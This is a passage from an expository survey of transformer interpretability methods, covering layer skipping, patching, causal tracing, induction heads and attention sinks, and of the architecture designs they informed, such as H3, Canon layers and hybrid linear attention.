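In the six-layer Eiffel Tower example, layers 2 and 3 each add (0, 0, 2), which raises the "French landmark" entry, and layer 4 adds (0, 3, 0) in response, which favours "Paris". Suppose that removing layer 2 weakens the landmark signal, so layer 4 adds only (0, 1, 0). The difference has length 2 and the original update has length 3, so $C(2,4)$ is 0.67. If layers 5 and 6 add what they did before, the final stream is (0, 4, 1) and "Paris" gets 97%, compared with 96% originally. Layer 4 clearly depends on layer 2, but the output barely changes, so looking only at the output would make layer 2 seem useless.

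In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the updates of later layers. The layers in the second half still mattered for the output, but they seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

A variant of the test separates what a layer computes for the current token from what it computes for later tokens. It skips the layer only up to some position in the text and measures changes only after that position, which the effect can reach only through attention. Another variant subtracts layer $s$'s contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without passing the change on. This separates the later layer's direct dependence on layer $s$ from effects that pass through the layers in between.

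Csordás and colleagues take the largest score over all positions and prompts, reasoning that a deep computation may need some layers only rarely. But one unusual token can then determine the result. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the share of layer pairs that score above 0.45. They leave out pairs whose skipped layer is in the first quarter of the model, because the first few layers matter in almost every design and would hide differences in later layers.

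### Swapping layers

A layer may be useful without needing its particular place in the order. To test this, researchers exchange layers $i$ and $j$ and measure the relative change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$P(i,j) = \frac{|\mathcal{L}_{\text{swapped}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}|}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}$$

If a swap raises the loss from 2.80 to 3.22, this permutation score is 0.15, the threshold Wang and colleagues use. They interpret high scores as a sign that layers do specialised work in a particular order. Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that some of these layers' operations can run in either order.

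A low permutation score may not mean wasted depth, because a model can apparently use its layers well even when the order of some blocks matters little. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) started training with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of the middle ones. At 1.7 billion parameters, the better of their two versions scored 18.6% on maths word problems, compared with 13.8% for a conventionally trained model. Skipping late layers harmed the grown models more than the conventional one, which suggests that they rely more on their depth, but swapping whole blocks of layers harmed them less.

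### A patching example in full

Deleting a layer removes everything it does, whereas activation patching can test one piece of information. It runs the model on two prompts that differ only in that piece and copies an internal value from one run into the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

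Take a 24-layer model and suppose that both names occupy the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and store every internal value. "Paris" gets 80% and "Rome" 5%.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". "Paris" gets 5% and "Rome" 80%.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. At the last token of the subject, replace the output of the layer 8 MLP with the stored clean value, and let the later layers continue from there. "Paris" now gets 40% and "Rome" 30%.

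Let $D$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The share of the effect restored is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $D$ is ln(80/5) = 2.77 in the clean run, −2.77 in the corrupted run and ln(40/30) = 0.29 in the patched run. The share restored is 3.06/5.55, or 55%. Repeating step 3 with other values might give a table like this:

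| Value copied from the clean run | "Paris" | "Rome" | $D$ | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP output, last subject token | 40% | 30% | 0.29 | 55% |
| Layer 8 attention output, last subject token | 6% | 78% | −2.56 | 4% |
| Stream after layer 20, last token of the prompt | 78% | 6% | 2.56 | 96% |
| One head in layer 18, last token of the prompt | 1% | 90% | −4.50 | −31% |

The 96% result is the least informative, because by layer 20 the last position has probably already received the answer. Copying the residual stream there copies the answer too, regardless of where the model computed it. The 55% result is more informative because it suggests that an MLP does something specific to the Eiffel Tower long before the prediction.

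The last row shows a head that works against the right answer. We could easily miss it if we measured the probability of "Paris" instead of $D$, because that probability can fall only from 5% to 1%, which is about 5% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in a real model and recommend using the difference in scores.

As Barez and colleagues warn, $R$ can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the two prompts produce nearly the same $D$. The direction of copying also changes what the experiment tests. Copying a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the model needs the original.

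### Following a connection

After step 3, every later component receives the patched value, so we don't know which of them used it. Path patching changes the value for only one component. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace the layer 8 MLP's term in the input to one head in layer 15 while all other components still receive the original. If the model's prediction of "Paris" recovers, that connection carries the relevant information.

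A circuit is a set of such connections that carries out a task. The ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) algorithm searches for circuits by working backwards from the output, patching each connection and deleting it if the output hardly changes. Each test requires a separate run of the model.

Gradients make this much cheaper. Edge attribution patching, which Barez and colleagues also describe, estimates the effect of patching the connection from $i$ to $j$ as

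$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the vector sent along the connection and $M$ is a measure of the output such as $D$. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the values differ by (2, 1), the estimate is 0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every connection at once. The formula assumes that the output responds in a straight line, which can fail badly where a softmax is involved. A head that puts 99.9% of its weight on one token hardly reacts to a small change in its scores, so the gradient is close to zero, even if a large change would turn its attention elsewhere.

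*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduces attention knockout, which tests whether information moves directly between two positions. Before the softmax, it sets the attention score from position $t$ to an earlier position $s$ to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layers. The weight $A_{t,s}$ becomes zero, and the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to one. Information from $s$ can still reach $t$ through a third position, so a small effect on the model's output doesn't prove that $t$ never uses information from $s$.

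### Graphs of the whole computation

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid patching altogether. Their method starts from the final stream at the last position and works downwards, keeping only the contributions whose importance exceeds a threshold. If a vector $y$ is a sum of parts $z_j$, the importance of each part depends on how close it lies to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

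Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing each proximity by the total of the proximities gives its share. For example, if $y$ = (4, 1) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 0), the proximities are 4 and 1, so the shares are 80% and 20%.

The method needs only the values from one ordinary run. Ferrando and Voita tried it on a standard test in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. The method found many of the heads that researchers had already identified by patching, as well as general-purpose heads that are active in most texts.

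Because this fast method changes nothing in the model, its routes show what went into the stream but not whether the output depended on it. For instance, it would treat the unused "French landmark" entry at the end of the Eiffel Tower example as important.

A different kind of graph breaks the MLPs into smaller parts. An MLP's individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore replace the MLP with a transcoder, which they train to reproduce the MLP's output using many units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic that uses cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

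For a given prompt, Circuit Tracer holds the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their recorded values. The influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by how strongly its output, after passing through the stream and the attention heads, matches the direction the second feature reads. Summing this over the layers the first feature writes to gives the strength of one arrow in an attribution graph. A person can label the features and follow the arrows from the prompt to the answer. But because the attention weights stay fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one token and not another. The transcoders also only approximate the MLPs, so researchers still need to test the graph by changing the original model.

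### What causal tracing found about facts

The best-known use of patching is now mainly of historical interest because it involved GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where the model recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings instead of substituting another landmark. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), this noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

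Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When Meng and colleagues restored the stream at a low layer but kept the outputs of later MLPs at their corrupted values, most of the recovery disappeared. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

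Geva and colleagues added to this work by tracing the order of events in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 questions for each. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in a band of middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring at earlier layers. In their account, early MLPs add many facts about the subject at its last token, then the relation reaches the last position, and finally attention heads in the upper layers extract the fact that fits the relation. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

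Later work has weakened parts of this account. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with a different subject, the peak in the middle MLPs became much less noticeable. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a different subject. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same MLPs one at a time, and that the peak was fairly weak when they restored only one layer.

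The account also varies between models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a strong effect of early attention in GPT-J but not in GPT-2 XL, although a further test suggested that this attention helps to recognise the subject's name rather than recall facts about it. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that early attention contributed more than the MLPs in models based on Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found extra early attention in Qwen, but the MLPs were still the main early site in all four models it tested. MLPs at the end of the subject therefore seem to matter in many models, but the original account was too clear-cut and too general.

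Being able to repair a model by changing a layer is weak evidence that the fault was in that layer, which matters to anyone who hopes to base a design on such results. Meng and colleagues rewrote facts by editing a single middle MLP, and the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports "surprising differences" between where tracing locates facts and where editing succeeds.

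### How an intervention can mislead

When a researcher removes one component, others may make up for it. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris". Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings back the whole effect, which makes both look essential. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections encourage such redundancy by letting a model spread its work over many parallel paths.

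Redundancy might also explain why two tests by Choe and colleagues gave different results for early attention in Qwen models. Restoring it had a large effect, but holding it at its corrupted values had little. They attribute the small effect to the second test not suppressing attention thoroughly enough, and early attention did matter when they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. Redundancy also makes the causal score harder to interpret, because a later layer gets a high score whether it changes its update to make up for a missing layer or can no longer do its job.

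An intervention can also produce values that never occur in normal use, and then the model may simply be malfunctioning. Zhang and Nanda examined this in GPT-2 Small with the Mary-and-John test. The heads that copy the answer normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. When the researchers swapped one name for another, the heads attended just as strongly to the new correct name. Adding noise instead split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Noise also made one helpful head appear harmful. Zero ablation carries a similar risk, as the missing constant 10 shows.

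The choice of contrast prompt also affects the result, so a head that shows no effect with one contrast may still matter. Ferrando and Voita looked at a test in which GPT-2 has to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original study used phrases ending in "01" as the contrast, but the heads that compare numbers are active in both prompts because the model still needs a number greater than 01. Those heads stood out when the contrast used "00" instead. In the Mary-and-John test, Zhang and Nanda found only one of three known answer-copying heads when they changed the second "John", but nearly all their methods found all three when they changed the first mention of both names.

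Even a carefully traced circuit is usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour they are meant to explain. The missing parts may include backup components and the handling of unusual cases, which a designer would need to know about before removing or replacing anything.

### Choosing a method for a design question

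The number of model runs needed rises steeply with the level of detail. The table gives approximate numbers for one text in a model with 80 layers of 64 heads each, about the size of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Question it can answer | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer skipping | Which later layers depend on this one? | 81 |
| Layer swapping | Can these two layers change places? | 3,161 |
| Attention knockout | At which layers does information reach the last token? | 81 |
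| Patching every head | Which heads carry the information behind this answer? | 5,122 |
| Path patching between heads | Which connections carry it? | 13 million |
| Gradient approximation | Which connections probably carry it? | 3 |

Layer skipping takes little compute because one run without layer $s$ gives a causal score for every layer above it. But a useful result needs many texts, and at frontier scale even a few thousand runs take a lot of compute. Zhang and Nanda worked with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Csordás and colleagues used only ten maths problems for most of their measurements on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Attribution graphs need few runs per prompt, but they require training transcoders for the whole model first.

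Skipping and swapping layers are the natural tests for a designer deciding whether a model needs more layers, or whether a new residual connection makes the late ones more useful. These tests work on ordinary text and don't require a theory of what each layer does, but they don't explain why a layer contributes little. Patching, knockout and attribution graphs are better suited to a specific failure, such as a fact that reaches the last token too late for the remaining layers to use it. However, a circuit for one type of question may have almost no effect on the model's overall loss.

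All these methods examine a model whose weights have adapted to its architecture. Deleting a layer shows how much the trained model relies on it, but a model trained without that layer from the start might perform the same computation in other layers. To judge a design change, researchers have to train models with and without it and apply the same test to both, as Kapl and colleagues did with their grown and conventional models.

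## Copying from earlier text: induction heads and short convolutions

When an unusual name begins to appear in a text for the second time, a good language model easily predicts the rest of it, even if the name never occurred in training. A circuit of two attention heads can do this. Researchers worked out its mechanism in small models, and since 2022 they have used it to test and build new architectures.

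### How two heads copy a word

Suppose a model reads "Zora Quill met Ben. Zora", where each word and the full stop is one token. It should predict "Quill" next.

At the second "Zora", the model has to get the answer from the position of "Quill", and the stream there needs some sign that "Zora" came just before. Attending to the first "Zora" doesn't help, because information only flows from earlier positions to later ones, so the stream there holds nothing about what follows.

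An early layer provides that sign. It has a previous-token head, which puts almost all its weight on the token before the current one and writes a copy of it into a separate subspace of the stream. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token and its keys from that subspace. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives these weights at the final "Zora":

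| Position | Token | Previous-token head writes | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zora | nothing | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | Quill | "after Zora" | 5 | 96.7% |
| 3 | met | "after Quill" | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | Ben | "after met" | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | . | "after Ben" | 0 | 0.7% |
| 6 | Zora | "after ." | 0 | 0.7% |

The induction head then copies "Quill" from position 2, which raises its score as the next token.

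A standard transformer needs two layers for this because only a second-layer key can match "the token that came after Zora". If we leave out normalisation, the key at position $s$ in the first layer is $W_K x_s$, which depends only on the token at $s$. In the second layer it is $W_K(x_s + p_s)$, where $p_s$ is the copy of the previous token.

### Evidence that models rely on it

Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for them in 34 transformers throughout training. They classed a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised the score of that following token.

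They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve with more preceding text, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change.

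On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, predictions changed as one would expect. Models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together may have a common cause. As Olsson and colleagues point out, this might simply be when a model first learns to combine heads from different layers, which could enable many other mechanisms too. So they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In each head $h$, they mixed the key at every position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

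$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + (1-\sigma(\alpha^h))\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a single learned number, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 0, the key at "Quill" is nearly the key of "Zora", so one head can do what would otherwise take two. If the circuit explains the jump, it should also appear in one-layer models with these "smeared keys". It did, and in deeper models it appeared earlier than it did without them.

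This is good evidence for small models, and so are the ablations. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning. But Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models, and they say they have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

The smeared-key formula is a very small convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring positions with the same weights throughout the text. Olsson and colleagues used it to test a hypothesis, not to propose a better model. Many language models now include similar convolutions, which were introduced through several lines of work.

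### H3: building a layer around the task

Attention is expensive for long texts because every token is compared with all earlier ones. State-space models avoid this by carrying a state of fixed size through the text. At each token $i$, they update the state $x_i$ from the input $u_i$ and read an output $y_i$ from it:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

In 2022, state-space models predicted text considerably worse than transformers. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks from the work on induction heads. In the first, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a" again, and has to output "2". Existing state-space models did badly on the first task and imperfectly on the second. Fu and colleagues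 concluded that these models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the text.

Their H3 layer supplies both. In its simplest form the output is

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are queries, keys and values as in attention. In the example, the shift part delivers the key of "a" one step late, when the model is reading "2". Multiplying it by the value of "2" ties the two together. The diagonal part keeps the result for the rest of the text, and when "a" returns, multiplying by its query lets the "2" through. The shift does what the previous-token head does in a transformer.

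The table shows scores for two-layer models on the small tasks and perplexities for models of about 125 million parameters, all trained on 50 billion tokens with the same settings.

| Design | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
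| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

This is a clear case of a known mechanism shaping a later design. Researchers described the circuit, others turned it into a test, and the parts of H3 correspond to the steps needed to pass that test. The gain over earlier state-space models was large, at least at this small scale.

The last column shows that H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrinks from 3.0 points of perplexity to 0.2 when both designs keep two attention layers. This fits the diagnosis, since attention layers can do the recall themselves. But it also means a designer could have got nearly the same result without H3, by using Gated State Spaces and keeping two attention layers.

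### Passing the test without fixing the fault

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) tested whether H3 had closed the recall gap with attention on ordinary text. They trained 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, some using attention and others using gated convolutions, the family that includes H3 and Hyena. They then divided the tokens in the test text into recall tokens and all others. A token counted as recall if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text but was rare in the training data.

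Only 6.4% of tokens met this definition, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap between the two families. The smallest H3 model in the main comparison had a perplexity of 6.75 on recall tokens, compared with 2.16 for a somewhat smaller attention model. On all other tokens the two were almost level, at 12.60 and 12.45. Even with 1.4 billion parameters, a Hyena model did worse on recall tokens than an attention model with 70 million.

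So H3 scored 99.8% on the test but still had much of the fault. Arora and colleagues explain that the test was too easy. Each text had one question, always at the end, and the vocabulary was tiny (ten tokens in H3's case). Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary much larger than the number of entries in the model's vectors. A convolution's weights are fixed after training, so it can't easily look back ten tokens in one sentence and 300 in the next. They also proved that gated convolutions need longer vectors as the text gets longer, while attention doesn't.

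They built a harder test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which contains several queries at different positions. As a targeted repair, they also added attention only where a pair of tokens repeats. The best of these hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap. Because the added attention did little except recall, this is unusually direct evidence that the repair caused the gain.

Arora and colleagues found the fault by sorting prediction errors, without looking inside the models. Research on induction heads had given them a reason to sort by repeated pairs.

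### Canon layers: local copying without attention

The other half of the circuit, passing a token's identity to its neighbour, takes up a whole attention head in a standard transformer. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compares this to shooting a bird with a cannon. The proposed alternative is the Canon layer, which adds to each vector a weighted sum of itself and the three before it:

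$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

The weights $w_0$ to $w_3$ are learned vectors. A transformer layer can have up to four such convolutions: one before attention, one on the queries, keys and values, one before the MLP, and one inside the MLP.

In a simple copying test, a one-layer transformer needed vectors with 128 entries to recall sequences of 500 tokens. With Canon layers, it needed only 16, the same as a two-layer transformer. This is similar to the smeared-key result, but with a practical component instead of an experimental one.

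The induction circuit probably isn't the whole explanation. Allen-Zhu also trained small models to follow chains of links listed in random order. The model had to name the item several links further on without writing down the steps in between. In one version, each link was 10 to 14 tokens long, far more than a Canon layer can span. The ordinary transformer failed completely, but the same model with Canon layers followed 16 links with high accuracy. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights helped a good deal. Allen-Zhu suggests that mixing neighbours gives attention better descriptions of multi-token items, which would be a broader benefit than reducing the work of one head.

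The argument about the circuit was one of several motives for the design. Allen-Zhu identifies its precursor as an earlier experiment in which simply averaging the most recent tokens worked surprisingly well on artificial grammars.

For a while there was little evidence of a benefit on ordinary text. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the gain for standard transformers was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) repeated the comparison with at least ten times as many tokens and better data. Both models in each pair used the same data, data order and seed, and Canon layers added at most 0.15% to the parameters.

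| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks, standard | With Canon | MMLU, standard | With Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 3 billion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| 8 billion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

These models trained on a trillion tokens. At every size, the worst Canon run had a higher average than the best standard run. The 8-billion-parameter Canon model reached the standard model's final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with about 28% fewer tokens. Even though Canon layers make each training step 2% to 3% slower, that would save about a quarter of the training time.

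Transformers usually encode word order by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on position, but the models with Canon layers rotated only a quarter of each head's entries. With both changes, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding a stated birth year among 4,000 tokens of unrelated text rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. The convolution may account for only part of this gain, because 4,000 tokens is close to the longest text these models saw in training, and Allen-Zhu had already found that using less rotation helps Canon models with longer texts. The large runs also compare scores and training curves, which don't show whether attention heads stopped copying the previous token once Canon layers could do it.

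The results changed between the two scales, which is a reason to be cautious about smaller studies. Zhao and colleagues found that most transformer modifications don't help, but they trained their main models on 23 billion tokens and could easily have missed a real gain as small as Canon's.

Allen-Zhu reports that two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since added short convolutions. Both apply them to the attention keys, where Olsson and colleagues did their mixing. Their adoption shows that the idea is practical at scale, but doesn't by itself measure the benefit.

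### Mixing linear and full attention

Linear attention is another way to avoid comparing every pair of tokens. Each head keeps a matrix $S_t$ as its memory, adds the current key and value to it, and reads from it with the query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The factors $\alpha_t$ make old content fade. This version is called gated linear attention. Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate version, first computes what the memory already returns for the current key and then writes only the correction. In both, the memory stays the same size however long the text is, whereas full attention has to store the keys and values of all previous tokens (the KV cache).

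We would expect recall to be worse because everything has to fit into one matrix. Allen-Zhu tested this in models with 8 billion parameters by scattering five sentences, each giving a person's year of birth, through unrelated text.

| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
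| 4,000 | 94.6% (with Canon) | at most 50.2% |

On standard benchmarks, the same linear models matched the transformers or did slightly better. A popular recall test was also too easy to reveal the problem, as had happened with H3. The test places one odd sentence about a "magic number" in a long text, and every model scored at least 99.4% with 500 tokens of text. Allen-Zhu thinks the sentence is so conspicuous that even a weak memory retains it.

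Many recent models therefore combine the two kinds of attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It has three layers of linear attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, for every layer of full attention. Only the full-attention layers need a growing cache, so the KV cache is up to 75% smaller. With a million tokens of context, the model generates text up to six times as fast.

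The *Kimi Linear* report compares its hybrid model with a full-attention model of the same size, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The hybrid scored 73.8 on MMLU, compared with 71.6 for the full-attention model, and 84.3 to 81.3 on RULER, a set of tests that includes recall from long texts. Across eight long-context measures it averaged 54.5 to the other model's 52.2, though it did slightly worse on three of them.

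The team chose the ratio by training smaller models with equal compute:

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Surprisingly, full attention alone did worse than most of the mixtures. Local mixing may be part of the reason. Kimi Linear's linear layers include a short convolution, and the full-attention baseline seems to have had none. Removing the convolution from the hybrid raised its perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70, a rise equal to two fifths of its lead over full attention. A fairer comparison would give the baseline Canon layers too.

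Allen-Zhu's results support this. Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average without Canon layers, but with them the two were within 0.3 points at every size and their training curves nearly coincided. Allen-Zhu infers that Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate update mostly mixed neighbouring tokens indirectly. That may be true for standard benchmarks but not for recall. In the Kimi team's small-scale tests, which included the recall task MQAR, models that write corrections learned the tasks, while Mamba2, which doesn't, failed all of them.

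Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how much full attention to keep. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared several ratios of linear to full attention at 340 million parameters, and the version of Gated DeltaNet that scored best on common benchmarks had no full attention. Keeping full attention in one layer out of four has nevertheless become common. Qwen3.5 uses this ratio, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The newer Kimi K3 uses about the same ratio, with 24 full-attention layers out of 93, according to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models.

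### The same convolution, found by search

*Primer* (2021) came out six months before Olsson and colleagues' work. It describes an automated search for better transformers, and one of its two main discoveries was a convolution over three tokens, applied to the queries, keys and values of every attention head. (The other, squaring the output of the MLP's activation function, was more effective.) Wider convolutions didn't help and sometimes did harm. The three-token convolution is nearly the same as the Canon layer inside attention, and the part applied to keys is a more flexible version of smeared keys. Allen-Zhu learned of *Primer* only after releasing the first version of the Canon paper.

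The mechanistic account was therefore not needed to discover the short convolution, but it explains why a key should contain the previous token. It also led to the correct prediction that one-layer models with such keys would learn to copy, which a search result doesn't provide. However, the experiments with long links show that this explanation covers only part of the benefit.

The test tasks were probably the more useful contribution. A recall test on a two-layer model takes little compute, and the Kimi team was still using MQAR in 2025 to compare designs. But a simplified test can leave out what makes the real problem hard, as happened with H3. Allen-Zhu considers copying and recall too shallow to test an architecture, because small models can solve them.

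The evidence that induction heads inspired a new design is strongest for H3. Few people would choose H3 today, but Allen-Zhu traces the short convolutions in Mamba and gated linear attention back to its shift component. This is a documented link between induction heads and Mamba, separate from the selective state updates that Orgad and colleagues cite. The circuit had less influence on hybrid models. Recall tests show why these models need some full attention, but Kimi Linear's designers chose how much to use by comparing models trained with different ratios.

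## Heavy attention to the first token: attention sinks and gates

Full attention lets models look up any earlier token, but trained models put much of their attention on the first one, which is usually just a marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B put at least 80% of their attention there on average, compared with 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter version. Researchers call a token that draws this much attention an attention sink.

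The name "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues, who in 2023 wanted models to process endless text with limited memory. Keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens saves memory, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that perplexity rose by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the cache. Permanently keeping four of them returned perplexity to its earlier level. This method, known as StreamingLLM, showed that models depend on these tokens even though they carry almost no meaning.

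### Why the attention has to go somewhere

In the text "Zora Quill met Ben. Zora", the induction head has nothing to copy at "Ben", because "Ben" hasn't occurred before. If all four tokens so far score 0, the softmax gives each a weight of 25%, and the head adds a useless blend of their values to the residual stream. Lowering every score to −10 doesn't change the weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

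A sink solves this. Suppose the first token always scores 5 and the vector the head copies from it is close to zero. At "Ben", the first token now gets $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 98% of the attention, so the head adds almost nothing. At the second "Zora", a match that scores 10 still gets 99.3% of the attention, so the head copies from the match.

Barbero and colleagues show a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found unusually short keys and values at the first token. The first token attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

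### A guard against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues think that there is a deeper reason for heads to do nothing. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. They prove a limit on how much a small change at token $i$ can affect the final vector at token $j$:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{L,j}}{\partial h_{0,i}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{A}^{(\ell)}$$

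A path consists of one position per layer. $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight along the path's step in layer $\ell$, summed over heads (with an extra term for staying in place), and $C$ is a constant. A sink takes weight away from all paths between ordinary tokens, so changes spread less.

This account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Larger models in the Llama family do have more sinks. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent when training texts had 128 tokens and became common with longer texts. In Gemma 7B, replacing one word, such as "greatest" with "best", changed the other tokens' vectors much more when the start marker was missing.

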